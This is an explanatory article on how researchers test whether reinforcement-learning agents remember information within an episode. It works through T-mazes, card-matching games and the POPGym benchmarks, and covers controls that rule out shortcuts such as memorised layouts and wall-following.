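# Testing whether reinforcement-learning agents remember: card-matching games and teleporting maze tasks

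## What a memory test for a learning agent has to show

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step it receives an observation, such as a camera image or a few numbers, chooses an action, and sometimes receives a reward, a number that represents success or failure. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. Training changes the policy so that the agent earns more reward per episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish.

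In some tasks, an agent needs only what it can currently observe. A player of noughts and crosses, for example, needs only the marks on the board. Other tasks depend on information that is no longer visible, so an agent does well only if it stored that information earlier. Researchers build such tasks to test whether an agent remembers. But agents often score well without remembering, so a high score is weak evidence of memory unless the test is designed to prevent this.

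### The T-maze and partial observability

The smallest useful example is a T-shaped corridor. The agent starts at the foot of the T, where a sign shows whether the goal is to the left or right. The sign drops out of view as the agent walks down the corridor, and at the junction it has to turn left or right.

Bakker's *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001) describes an early version for learning agents, in which each observation is just three digits. At the start the agent receives 011 or 110, depending on where the goal is. After that it receives 101 in every corridor cell and 010 at the junction, wherever the goal is. A correct turn earns 4 points and a wrong one loses 0.1. Either turn ends the episode, and the goal is placed at random for the next one.

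The digits 010 don't include any information about the sign. This is an example of partial observability, which means that the current observation leaves out information the agent needs to choose the best action. An agent that uses only the current observation can do no better than guess at the junction. In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) calculated how much memory matters in their own version, the Passive T-Maze. The best possible policy earns an expected total reward of 1.0, while the best policy without memory earns 0.5.

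A policy for a fully observable task needs only the current state s_t. Under partial observability, it needs the history h_t = (o_0, a_0, …, o_t), which contains all observations and actions so far. Histories grow long, so most agents compress them into a memory state m_t = f(h_t) and act on that. The agent learns f during training, and a good f retains information that later decisions depend on, such as the sign, while discarding irrelevant details, such as the corridor.

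### Weights and within-episode memory

A trained neural network holds information in its weights and its internal state. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay the same from one test episode to the next. The internal state builds up during an episode and is normally erased when the episode ends.

A memory test for agents checks whether an agent remembers a fact it picked up within the episode. In Bakker's T-maze, the goal's side is random, so the weights can hold the general rule (turn the way the sign pointed) but not which sign appeared this time. If the goal were always on the left, the agent would learn to turn left and score perfectly without using the sign.

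Research papers have often used "memory" for two different abilities. Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, separate them with two terms from psychology. Declarative memory is for facts that an agent uses within a single episode, and procedural memory is for skills that it carries across episodes or environments. An agent can have very good procedural memory without any declarative memory.

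### What an agent can store, and what it can learn to store

A memoryless, or feedforward, agent computes its action from the current observation alone. A recurrent agent carries a fixed-size internal state from step to step and updates it with each new observation. The most common recurrent network in this work is the LSTM (long short-term memory), whose learned gates control what the network writes to the state, reads from it and erases. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, read a fixed number of recent steps all at once. They cannot use anything older unless the designer adds another mechanism.

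External memory is a separate store of many records. *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (Wayne, Hung and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which the agent writes a new row into a table at every step. To read from the table, the network produces a search key, compares it with the rows and gets back an average of the most similar ones. Such a store can hold far more than the state of a recurrent network can.

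An agent with enough memory to hold a fact must still learn to store it. In the T-maze, the reward at the end has to influence how the network processes the sign at the start, perhaps fifty steps earlier. Training traces the result backwards through the network's steps, but engineers cut the trace off after a set number of steps to save computation. Wayne and colleagues call this number the training window and write it as τ. They note that agents can struggle to learn at all when τ is shorter than the typical delay between storing a fact and needing it.

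The window is not an absolute limit. *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) describes a T-maze in which the agent sees a cue and then spends 280 steps in a tiny space where its actions have no effect. One network design learned the task consistently even with a heavily shortened window. The paper sensibly cautions that the agent has only one bit to remember, and that a large network with random starting weights may happen to preserve that bit from the start.

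How long an agent can remember the cue depends on its network and the training method. Bakker's LSTM agent succeeded in all ten runs for corridors of up to 50 steps and gradually got worse in longer ones, while two older designs failed at much shorter lengths. Ni and colleagues, using newer training methods, found that LSTM agents began to fail at 250 steps and even scored below the 0.5 expected from guessing, while transformer agents solved mazes that required a memory of 1,500 steps. However, those transformers could read the whole episode at once, so the cue stayed within their input.

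Ni and colleagues then moved the sign one step to the left of the starting point, so that the agent had to walk away from the junction to read it. Both Transformer and LSTM agents now failed at 250 steps. The task required almost the same memory as before, but credit assignment (working out which earlier action led to a later reward) had become harder, because the step towards the sign is rewarded only at the very end. An agent may therefore fail a memory test even when its memory is adequate.

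### Measuring how much memory a task demands

Words like "long-term" mean a few dozen steps in one paper and thousands in another. Cherepanov and colleagues propose a measure that they call the correlation horizon:

ξ = t_r − t_e − Δt + 1

The informative event begins at step t_e and has duration Δt, and the decision that depends on it comes at step t_r. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026), which chains T-mazes together so that each new cue cancels the last, restates the definition with Δt as the number of steps the event lasts. For a sign visible only at step 0 and a turn at step 50, ξ = t_r − t_e − Δt + 1 = 50 − 0 − 1 + 1 = 50.

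A task may contain many pairs of events and decisions, each with its own ξ. Cherepanov and colleagues call the task memory-intensive when the smallest ξ exceeds 1. In their T-maze example, they enter a one-step cue as Δt = 0, which gives ξ = 51. Using Δt = 1 instead would make little difference over a long corridor, but it matters at the threshold. With Δt = 1, a decision one step after the cue has ξ = 1 and does not qualify, although a memoryless agent could not make it. The threshold therefore fits the Δt = 0 convention better.

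The measure is useful when compared with K, the number of recent steps an agent can read directly. If ξ is no greater than K, the agent can still read the fact, and Cherepanov and colleagues call this short-term memory. If ξ is greater than K, the agent must have carried the fact forward by some other means, which they call long-term memory. They tested a transformer agent with K = 14 in a small grid maze with a cue at the start. Its success rate was high when the corridor length varied (ξ from 7 to 22), but it failed when the corridor was fixed at the longest setting (ξ = 22). Success on the easier episodes had hidden this failure, which is a good reason to check the smallest gap in a task before believing claims about the largest.

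ξ measures time and leaves out quantity. A sign with R possible values requires log₂ R bits, so an ordinary left-or-right sign requires one bit however long the corridor is. The T-maze remains in use for exactly this kind of bookkeeping. In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026), recurrent networks learned to copy an expert's turns, and the experimenters measured how much information about the cue each network carried. Every successful network carried at least the predicted amount down the corridor and nothing after the junction. Success itself was patchy. In one set of runs with a one-bit cue, all eight networks succeeded with corridors of 5 and 10 cells, three of eight with 40, and five of eight with 80.

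### Rival explanations

The most familiar way for an agent to score well without remembering is to learn the layout in training. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Wijmans, Savva and colleagues trained blind agents to walk to given coordinates in virtual copies of real houses. An agent trained in a single house, with one fixed coordinate system, learned the shortest paths there. It reached the goal 100% of the time in that house and 0% in new ones. Procedural generation, which creates a new layout by algorithm for each episode, rules out this explanation.

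A visible goal or cue is harder to guard against because the agent's own behaviour can make it visible. *Explain My Surprise* (2022) reports on a 3D task in which a coloured column shows the agent which objects to collect. The designers expected the agent to walk away and have to remember the colour for a long time before choosing an object. Instead, a memoryless agent learned to keep the column in sight the whole time, even in a room full of view-blocking walls.

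Good search habits, such as following a wall, can also get an agent through many mazes without memory. Wijmans and colleagues tested a classic procedure that heads straight for the goal and follows the wall whenever it hits one. With an oracle that indicated whether left or right was the better way round, it reached the goal every time. Their trained agents, which did rely on memory, succeeded about 95% of the time. Success rate would therefore rank the wall-follower higher, but path length distinguishes them, since the agents' routes were about 63% as efficient as the shortest path and the wall-follower's only 46%. Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, tried to discourage wall-following with a small penalty for touching walls.

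An agent can also fail a memory test because it did not recognise what it saw, even if its memory works. If it cannot tell a left-pointing sign from a right-pointing one, it will turn at random however well it stores what it saw. Wayne and colleagues argue that this is a real problem for agents that learn from images, because learning what to extract from an image through reward alone is slow and indirect. A perception control tests for this by making the signs very easy to tell apart, keeping the delay the same, and checking whether the agent's performance recovers.

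### Kinds of evidence

The simplest evidence is a score gap between an agent with memory and one without. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, choose tasks by looking for a related gap, checking whether an agent does better when it receives more of the missing information directly and other things are roughly equal. Other things often differ, though. On simulated walking bodies, they found that recurrent agents with some sensor readings masked often beat memoryless agents that had every reading. The recurrent agents' advantage can't be explained by their filling in missing information, because the memoryless agents already had all of it. Widening the network also raised scores, which is another reason to match the agents closely before crediting memory.

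An agent shows evidence of memory if it returns to a goal faster than it first found it within a single episode. After the agent finds the goal, the experimenter teleports it to a new starting point without changing the goal's location or the layout. The first-to-later latency ratio is the time the agent takes to find the goal the first time divided by the average time it takes on later finds. An agent that takes 300 steps at first and 100 on average afterwards has a ratio of 3. A ratio near 1 means that finding the goal once didn't help the agent find it again. Dhiman and colleagues point out that the ratio is informative only if the goal's location is unknown when the episode begins. An agent that learned the location in training goes straight there on the first attempt, so its ratio is near 1 even though its score is excellent.

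Psychologists were treating faster returns to a place as a sign of memory long before anyone tested software this way. In the early 1980s, the neuroscientist Richard Morris devised a test in which a rat swims in a pool of cloudy water until it finds a platform just below the surface. *Morris water maze* (Morris, 2008) describes a version in which the experimenter moves the platform every day. On the day's first trial, the rat cannot know where the platform is and usually searches for about a minute. On the second trial it gets there much faster, which experimenters take as memory for the place. Rats with complete damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for spatial memory, never show this improvement, even after long training. The usual control is to make the platform visible. A rat that still cannot reach it may have poor sight or little motivation, so its slow times can't be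 used to judge its memory. In another common test, experimenters remove the platform and record where the rat looks for it.

Researchers can also inspect a software agent's memory directly by training a probe, a small separate model that reads a fact out of the agent's internal state. The blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues had no collision sensor, yet a simple probe predicted from their internal state whether the last action had ended in a collision. Its accuracy was 98%, compared with 50% for guessing. Wayne and colleagues used the same method to recover the position of a goal. A probe can show that the agent's internal state contains the information, but not that the agent acts on it.

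Ablation, which means removing one part of an agent and measuring how its performance changes, can test whether the agent uses its memory. Wijmans and colleagues restricted their agents' memory to the last k steps. With k = 1, success dropped to almost nothing, and performance kept improving until k reached about a thousand. An agent trained with a full memory might perform badly when it suddenly loses most of it, whatever it had stored there, so they also trained agents from the start under a fixed limit. Even with 256 steps, the largest limit they could train, these agents did not match those with unlimited memory.

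A holdout test evaluates the agent on layouts, sizes or objects absent from its training. Tests in new houses revealed that the agent trained in one house had memorized it, and tests with new corridor lengths can be just as revealing. Cherepanov and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM on T-mazes of set lengths and then lengthened the corridor. The transformer succeeded only up to the length it had trained on. The LSTM remembered the sign over longer corridors than those in training, provided the training corridors were fairly short. With training corridors of 600 or 900 steps, the LSTM failed to learn the task while the transformer still succeeded, so anyone comparing them only at those lengths would have concluded that the transformer had the better memory.

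## Matching pairs of cards from memory

To solve a T-maze, an agent has to remember one bit for a long time. In the children's card game Memory, also called Concentration, a player has to remember many facts, but only for a few moves. The cards lie face down in a grid. The player turns one over, then tries to turn over its partner. If the first card shows a picture the player has already seen on another card, they can be sure of a match only if they remember where that card is.

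Psychologists used the game before AI researchers did. Washburn and Gulledge (2002), in *A Species Difference in Visuospatial Memory in Adult Humans and Rhesus Monkeys*, gave a computer version to university students and to monkeys, who turned the cards with a joystick. Wayne and colleagues built a version for learning agents. Three of their four agents did not solve it, although the researchers called it "a very simple task that RL agents should easily solve".

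### The rules and the limit of 24 moves

For each game, the program draws eight pairs of cards from Omniglot, a public collection of handwritten characters, and deals them at random onto a 4 × 4 grid. The agent starts with a blank observation. On every move it picks a position and sees the card there as a 32 × 32 pixel grey image. The card then turns face down. If the cards from two consecutive moves match, the agent earns 1 point and both cards leave the grid, so their positions show a blank from then on. The game lasts 24 moves, and an agent that clears the grid early earns a bonus point for each remaining move.

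In the ordinary card game, players turn over two cards at a time, and each attempt ends before the next begins. In the agents' version, attempts overlap, so a card that doesn't match the previous card can still match the next one.

Wayne and colleagues chose 24 moves because a perfect player never needs more. Looking at every card once takes 16 moves. Whenever a first look reveals the partner of a card seen earlier, the player returns to that earlier card, which takes one more move. With eight pairs, the player makes at most eight of these returns, for a maximum of 24 moves.

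A pair needs no return look if the player happens to turn over its two cards in a row. The 16 first looks include 15 pairs of consecutive looks, each with a 1 in 15 chance of revealing a match, so a perfect player gets one such lucky pair per game on average and clears the grid in an average of 23 moves. In a deal with no lucky pairs, a single wasted look leaves the last pair unmatched.

On a board of four cards, for example, a perfect player needs at most 4 + 2 = 6 moves by the same count. Suppose that cards 1 to 4 show A, B, A and B.

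| Move | Card turned | Picture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | First look |
| 2 | 2 | B | First look, no match |
| 3 | 3 | A | First look; the player has seen A at card 1 |
| 4 | 1 | A | Return look, 1 point |
| 5 | 4 | B | First look; the player has seen B at card 2 |
| 6 | 2 | B | Return look, 1 point |

Only move 4 depends on remembering a picture. After that move, the two remaining cards must match, so the player needs to know only which positions are empty. Other deals take fewer moves. The order A, B, B, A takes five, and A, A, B, B takes four.

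### What a player without memory can expect

When a player with no memory turns a card on the full-sized board, the card's partner is at one of the 15 other positions and the player cannot tell which. The next move therefore makes a match with a probability of at most about 1/15. A game of 24 moves contains 23 consecutive pairs of moves, so the player can expect at most about 23/15 matches, or 1.5 of the eight pairs. The true figure is a little lower because some moves land on empty positions.

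A player that remembered only which positions it had visited would gain little. It could avoid empty positions and combinations that had already failed, but it would still have to guess where each picture was.

The animal study *A Species Difference in Visuospatial Memory* (Washburn, Gulledge and Martin, 2003) counted errors in games with no move limit and compared them with those of a computer player that chose at random. The random player averaged 2, 6, 12, 20 and 30 errors on boards of two to six pairs. This matches the formula n(n − 1) for n pairs. With k pairs left, a random attempt succeeds on average once in every 2k − 1 tries, so the player makes an average of 2k − 2 errors before each success. For eight pairs, the formula gives 56 errors.

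Small boards are much weaker tests of memory. On the four-card board, a player that picks at random among the other three positions finds, on average, about 1.1 of the two pairs in six moves, which is more than half, compared with less than a fifth of the pairs on the 16-card board.

The card game also rules out most other explanations for a high score, so an agent that regularly clears the grid must be remembering what it saw. The cards are dealt anew each game, so the agent cannot have stored their positions in its weights. It sees one card at a time and cannot keep another in view, unlike the memoryless agent that kept the coloured column in sight. No search habit can find the matches either, because the positions follow no pattern.

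The player must also remember a lot. There are 15 × 13 × 11 × 9 × 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 2,027,025 ways to arrange eight pairs on the grid, and specifying one of them takes almost 21 bits. In the worst case, the player has to remember eight different pictures and their positions at once. But it never has to remember a card for more than 23 moves, less than half the length of the 50-step corridors in which Bakker's LSTM agent always succeeded.

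### Four agents with different memories

All four agents use the same kind of image network to turn a picture into a list of numbers. They differ in where they store earlier observations and how they learn what to store.

RL-LSTM passes the list of numbers to an LSTM with 50 units, and calculates the probability of each action from the LSTM's state. RL-MEM adds an external memory with 40 rows of 100 numbers, which is more than enough for one row per move. When the network searches it with a key k, the weight of row M_j in the average it gets back is

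w_j = exp(β cos(k, M_j)) / Σ_i exp(β cos(k, M_i))

The cosine measures how similar the key and the row are, and β controls how sharply the reading concentrates on the best match. RL-DNC replaces the LSTM with a Differentiable Neural Computer, an earlier and more complex network with external memory. The computation it requires grows with the square of the number of steps, so Wayne and colleagues used it only for this short game.

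In these three agents, reward trains everything: the image network, the writing, the searching and the choice of action. The basic update is

Δθ ∝ Σ_t R_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | h_t)

where θ stands for the agent's weights, R_t is the total reward from step t onwards, and π_θ(a_t | h_t) is the probability that the agent gave to the action it took. The update makes actions more likely when good results followed them. It contains no direct instruction to store a picture. The agent can learn that storing one was useful only if this happens to lead to a point later. Early in training that signal is very weak, because an agent that cannot yet use its memory scores its one or two pairs by luck.

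The fourth agent is MERLIN, short for Memory, RL, and Inference Network. It has a memory-based predictor, which learns what to store, and a separate policy, which chooses the moves. Before each observation, the predictor uses its memory to forecast a compact description of what will come next. It then corrects the forecast using the new observation and produces a list of 100 numbers, z_t. Other networks use z_t to reconstruct the picture, previous action and previous reward, and to predict the rewards still to come. The predictor stores z_t in the next row of the memory.

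Its training reduces this loss at each step:

L_t = −log p(o_t, R_t | z_t) + D_KL(q_t ‖ p_t)

The first term is large when z_t is a poor basis for reconstructing the observation o_t or predicting the future reward R_t. The second term measures how far the forecast p_t was from the corrected version q_t.

This trains MERLIN to store every picture, however the game turns out, because it can't redraw a character from a record that lacks the strokes. The record also has to contain the previous action, which in this game is the card's position. The policy can search the memory, but the designers blocked its training signal from changing the predictor. Reward still has some influence on what MERLIN stores, since the predictor has to forecast it. When Wayne and colleagues removed parts of the agent and tested it on several of their tasks, they found that it depended heavily on its memory and on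 predicting observations and rewards together.

### MERLIN's success and the other agents' failure

Wayne and colleagues trained five copies of each agent. Only MERLIN solved the game, by learning an optimal strategy. Copies of the same agent differed very little.

The researchers also recorded what MERLIN read from its memory during a game. On move 5 it turned over a card and retrieved the record of the most similar picture it had seen. On move 6 it turned over that earlier card and scored. MERLIN's score already shows that it remembers, but its policy could be using either its own LSTM or the external memory. The timing of the retrieval suggests that the external memory supplied the card's position. This is one game, chosen as an illustration. A more direct test would be to blank the relevant row of memory just before the move and check whether the agent then missed.

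The failures are harder to interpret. A short training window cannot explain them in the card game. Every agent's window was 24 steps, which covered the whole game, so training could connect each point with the first look that made it possible. In Wayne and colleagues' 3D tasks, the window was 20 steps, or 1.3 seconds, in runs of up to six minutes. Making it ten times longer helped the reward-trained agents on some of those tasks, although they stayed behind MERLIN.

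Lack of space can't explain RL-MEM's failure either, as it had 40 rows for 24 moves. Wayne and colleagues conclude that memories trained only by reward are "less able to learn to write essential information into memory". This fits the results, but the agents also differed in other ways, including the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment), which was 10⁻⁴ for MERLIN's policy and 10⁻⁵ for the reward-trained agents. This difference isn't necessarily unfair, because the best rate for one network may be wrong for another, but it makes it harder to attribute the whole gap to what each agent learned to store.

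Later work showed that a reward-trained agent can match MERLIN on other tasks. In *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning*, Parisotto, Song and colleagues (2019) trained a modified transformer without MERLIN's extra objective of predicting observations. They used DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in 3D environments, only some of which depend heavily on memory, and scaled the scores so that a human gets 100. The transformer scored 117.6, MERLIN 115.2 and an LSTM 99.3, although MERLIN had ten times as many training steps and used a different learning algorithm. An ordinary transformer scored only 5.0, so the modifications were essential. Parisotto and colleagues did not test the card game, but their results count against Wayne and colleagues' broader prediction that future large-scale agents will need predictive modelling as well as memory.

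### Recognising a card and remembering it

Each time an agent turns over a card, the game rotates the character on it by up to 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) in either direction, shifts it by up to 2 pixels along each axis, and enlarges it by up to 15%. Wayne and colleagues added these changes to make perception harder. An agent might therefore store a card perfectly and still fail to recognise it the next time. In RL-MEM, for example, the second view might produce a search key that doesn't resemble the record of the first.

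MERLIN's training helps with both problems. Reconstructing pictures trains its image network to detect which strokes are present and ensures that the memory contains them. The comparison with RL-MEM changes both factors at once, so it can't show which one caused the difference in results.

The experimenters could add a perception control by leaving the pictures unaltered or replacing them with symbols that are trivial to tell apart. Success would mean that RL-MEM's trouble was recognizing the cards, while failure would mean that it had not learned to store them or to use what it stored. Wayne and colleagues report neither version, but others have since built symbolic games. In the one from *Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), each card is an integer.

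Washburn and Gulledge had the same problem with their monkeys. The students made far fewer errors than a random player, while the monkeys made at least as many and often more. The monkeys did not improve when the researchers replaced coloured rectangles with more distinctive pictures and letters. Washburn and Gulledge did run a control, in which each monkey saw one picture, waited ten seconds, and then chose between that picture and a new one. The monkeys were right 92% of the time, so poor eyesight or confusion between the pictures could not explain their results in the card game.

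The monkeys showed some memory despite their poor average. Washburn and Gulledge gave them a very easy version with three cards, two of which matched. The monkeys finished 32% of these games with exactly one error, compared with 22% for a random player, a difference that would very rarely arise by chance. Yet they averaged 2.53 errors per game, compared with 2 for the random player, because in some games they repeated the same wrong choice over and over. A low-scoring agent might similarly have a partial memory that its average hides, so it's worth looking at the distribution of its scores and at its repeated mistakes.

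The follow-up by Washburn and colleagues divided the card game into its components. Two monkeys had to pick the picture they had seen on the screen five seconds earlier, regardless of its position. They were right 89% of the time after seeing two pictures and 60% after seeing four, where guessing would give 25%. Six monkeys also did better than chance at remembering which dots on a screen they had already visited. But monkeys had difficulty combining the two kinds of information. In the last experiment, two monkeys had to put a picture back where it had been. They were right 60% of the time when they had only one picture to remember, but 38% of the time, about chance, when the other boxes had also contained pictures.

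These monkeys could remember what they had seen and where they had been, but not which things they had seen in which places. An agent could have the same problem. MERLIN's training forces each record to include both the picture and the position. RL-MEM receives both as input but has to learn from reward alone that they belong together, so it could fail the game even if it recognized every picture and had plenty of memory.

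*Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) tested agents on a simpler task. The agent sees a coloured square for five seconds, collects apples in another room for 30 seconds, and then has to pick the same colour from four squares. A simplified relative of MERLIN that also reconstructs its observations learned the task. A comparable agent with an external memory but no reconstruction did worse, and an LSTM agent without external memory did only slightly better than chance.

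This comparison is cleaner than the one between MERLIN and RL-MEM because Hung and colleagues removed the reconstruction and kept the external memory. A plain coloured square is also much easier to recognise than a tilted handwritten character. The agent without reconstruction still did poorly, which suggests that difficult pictures don't fully explain such failures. Hung and colleagues think reconstruction helps by giving the stored records stable features that a later search can find. But their delay was about 450 steps, so the result may not apply to a game of 24 moves.

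Another approach is to teach an agent to recognise the pictures before testing its memory. Limbacher, Özdenizci and Legenstein (2022), in *Memory-enriched computation and learning in spiking neural networks through Hebbian plasticity*, did this with Omniglot, which contains 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. They first trained an image network to place drawings of the same character close together, then connected it to a simple associative memory and trained the two together. The combined network saw five unfamiliar characters once each, each paired with a number. When shown a new drawing of one of them, it gave the right number 92.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It was trained on correct answers rather than reward, so it isn't directly comparable to RL-MEM, but it shows that a simple memory can handle Omniglot characters when the image network represents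 them well. Giving RL-MEM a pretrained image network would be another useful control for the card game.

### Changing the pictures and the number to remember

Wayne and colleagues came closer to separating recognition from memory in another task, arbitrary visuomotor mapping, which comes from research on monkeys. A screen shows the agent a picture surrounded by four targets, and the agent has to move its gaze to the target that goes with the picture. The first time a picture appears, the correct target lights up green. When the picture appears again, all four targets are black, and the agent has to remember which direction to look. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 1.

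*Psychlab* (Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2018), which presents a virtual psychology laboratory for agents, describes the task as a test of recall for a growing list of pairings. The task starts with one picture, and the program adds another each time the agent answers correctly k times in a row with k pictures in the set. A guesser is right a quarter of the time, so it would get four unaided answers right in a row only once in 256 attempts. Reaching a long list is therefore good evidence of memory.

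Because the list grows, experimenters can plot accuracy against the number of pictures. With one picture, the agent only has to remember a direction, but with two it also has to tell the pictures apart. If it does well on short lists and badly on long ones, it can evidently recognise at least some of the pictures, so the problem is more likely to be memory. Recognition could still be the cause, since a longer list is also more likely to contain two pictures that look alike.

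Changing the type of picture while keeping the list the same length tests recognition more directly. Wayne and colleagues trained MERLIN on pictures from a study of human visual memory, and it made almost no errors. They then tested it, without further training, on artificial images made of coloured shapes and letters. MERLIN still performed well, and its accuracy began to fall only at longer lists than a human's did. If it had learned to recognise only the training pictures, it should have struggled even with short lists. The human comparison is weak, though, because it rests on one person, the task's creator, who played six 90-second rounds with each set of pictures.

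An agent's eyesight can limit its score on tests like these. Leibo and colleagues measured the vision of UNREAL, a leading agent of the time, by having it identify the direction of the gap in a C-shaped ring as the ring got smaller. UNREAL had worse visual acuity than humans even when both saw the screen at the same resolution, and it learned faster about large targets than small ones. When they gave it a simple model of foveal vision, which provides more detail at the centre of gaze, it scored higher on these tests and on ordinary 3D tasks.

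The reward-trained agents also did much worse than MERLIN on visuomotor mapping. But Wayne and colleagues report accuracy by list length, and results for the switch to new images, only for MERLIN and the human, so these tests of recognition leave out the agents whose recognition was in doubt. The training window could again explain those agents' poor performance, because it covered only 20 steps of a 1,350-step round.

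## Memory tasks without pictures: POPGym and POBAX

Representing each card as a number avoids the recognition problems of the pictured game. Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues (2023) built *POPGym*, a set of 15 memory tasks, and used short lists of numbers as observations mainly to save computing time. They note that agents take about ten times as long to learn from images, and that many POPGym agents finish training in under two hours on one ordinary graphics card.

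The tasks differ in what the agent has to remember. In Repeat Previous, it must output the value it saw a fixed number of steps ago. In Count Recall, it must say how many times a particular card has appeared. In Battleship, it fires at hidden ships and learns only whether each shot hit. Concentration is a symbolic version of the card-matching game, and only MERLIN solved the version with pictures.

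### Concentration with numbers for cards

Concentration follows the card game, in which the player turns over two cards at a time. According to the POPGym documentation, each match is worth 1/26, so finding all 26 pairs in a standard deck earns a total of 1. The player loses points for failed attempts, and the total for a game lies between −1 and 1.

The difficulty depends on the number of decks and on whether cards must match by colour or by rank. On a full board with one deck, a player who picks the second card at random matches the first card's colour 49% of the time (25/51) but its rank only 6% of the time (3/51). A score is therefore hard to interpret without a memoryless agent's score at the same level for comparison.

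Morad and colleagues trained 13 kinds of network, two of which have no memory of past cards. One is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which uses only the current observation. The other is the positional MLP, which also receives the number of the current step. The remaining networks could store up to 256 numbers, and the training window covered the whole episode. Each score below is the mean reward in the best phase of a training run, averaged over three runs.

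| Network | What it can use | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Current observation | −0.050 | −0.178 | −0.833 |
| Positional MLP | Current observation and step number | −0.048 | −0.175 | −0.831 |
| Frame stacking | Last four observations | −0.146 | −0.185 | −0.829 |
| Temporal convolutional network | Last four observations | 0.253 | −0.157 | −0.830 |
| IndRNN | Recurrent state | 0.142 | −0.256 | −0.849 |
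| GRU | Recurrent state | −0.039 | −0.189 | −0.829 |
| LSTM | Recurrent state | −0.080 | −0.185 | −0.829 |

The game was still hard without pictures. At the Easy level, the temporal convolutional network, which slides a learned filter over recent steps, and IndRNN, a recurrent network with simplified internal connections, clearly beat the MLP. The widely used GRU and LSTM did not. At Medium, the convolutional network's lead shrank to 0.02, and at Hard all 13 networks scored between −0.849 and −0.828.

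These results can't rule out that recognising the pictures hindered agents in the pictured game, because POPGym also made the game bigger. Specifying which cards match takes almost 21 bits on Wayne and colleagues' 16-card board, about 48 bits for a 52-card deck matched by colour, and about 133 bits for a 52-card deck matched by rank.

The best score is also weaker evidence of memory than it looks, because the convolutional network receives only the last four steps, too few to include the positions of cards turned over long before. Frame stacking, which joins the last four observations together, covers the same steps but scored 0.4 lower and did worse than the MLP. The difference must therefore come from how the two networks process the information or how well they trained.

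Morad and colleagues suspect that the training algorithm was partly to blame for the poor results in their games. They used only one, PPO (proximal policy optimization), and on several games all 13 networks ended up with nearly the same reward. They chose its settings by trial and error on two of the simplest tasks and kept them for the rest. Tao and colleagues argue that differences in tuning and testing explain why memory appeared not to help in POPGym's Battleship. After they tuned PPO for their own version of the game, agents with memory did better than agents without it.

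### What a clock can do

The positional MLP was a useful control in Count Recall at the Medium level. It scored −0.519 without remembering any cards, close to the GRU's −0.528 and the LSTM's −0.538, while the plain MLP scored −0.907. The longer a game has lasted, the more often any given card is likely to have appeared, so an agent can guess fairly well from the step number alone. A recurrent network can count steps in its internal state, and the GRU and LSTM may have remembered little else.

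On the Easy level, by contrast, the LSTM scored 0.509 and the positional MLP scored −0.409, so the LSTM must have stored something about the cards themselves.

Morad and colleagues found the same problem in a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart without seeing the position of either. The positional MLP nearly solved the easiest version, although the step number does not reveal the missing positions. In mazes, even the plain MLP was hard to beat. In the hardest exploration maze, it scored 0.858 and the LSTM scored −0.206. They think that memoryless agents get through mazes by following walls, and that researchers who test a new memory model only on navigation may be measuring something other than memory, such as the number of weights in the network.

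### The same game with and without hidden information

Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, brought back images and added a better control by making a fully observable and a partially observable version of each of their ten games. The two versions have the same rules, actions and image format, and differ only in the information on the screen.

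In BattleShip, the agent moves a cursor around a grid and fires at the square beneath it. The full version shows every past hit and miss, while the partial version shows only the marker under the cursor. In Navigator, the agent must reach a treasure without touching TNT. The partial version shows the treasure and the TNT on the first step, and afterwards only the agent's position. In AutoEncode, the agent watches a sequence of cards and must play it back in reverse. The full version leaves the sequence on the screen.

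Among the networks they tested were an MLP and the LRU (linear recurrent unit), a recurrent network with a simple update rule. At the easiest level, the average scores were:

| Game | MLP, full view | MLP, partial view | LRU, full view | LRU, partial view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BattleShip | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Navigator | 0.88 | −0.20 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| AutoEncode | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

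The BattleShip result is good evidence of memory. Without the old markers, the MLP's score fell by 0.50 and the LRU's by only 0.02. Both played well with the markers, so the MLP's drop came from losing that information, and the LRU must have kept it in its own state.

Images evidently did not prevent the LRU from remembering. In POPGym's Battleship, which has no images, the GRU scored −0.320 at the Easy level and the MLP −0.325, so memory made almost no difference. This comparison suggests that removing images is neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent to use its memory. It doesn't show that images help, because the two games have different rules and the researchers used different training algorithms.

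Wang and colleagues define two measures for this kind of comparison, where J is an agent's average total reward:

Observability Gap = J(memory agent, full view) − J(memory agent, partial view)

Memory Bias = J(memory agent, full view) − J(memoryless agent, full view)

The Observability Gap is how much a memory agent's score drops when it has to work out the state of the game from past observations. Memory Bias is how much adding the memory network changes the score when there is nothing to remember. For the LRU in BattleShip, the gap is 0.69 − 0.67 = 0.02 and the bias is 0.69 − 0.70 = −0.01.

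A small Observability Gap can also mean that the agent is bad at the game. A network called TTTL, which updates some of its own weights as it plays, scored 0.06 in both versions of BattleShip. Its gap is zero, but its bias is 0.06 − 0.70 = −0.64, which shows that it never learned to play, even when it could see everything.

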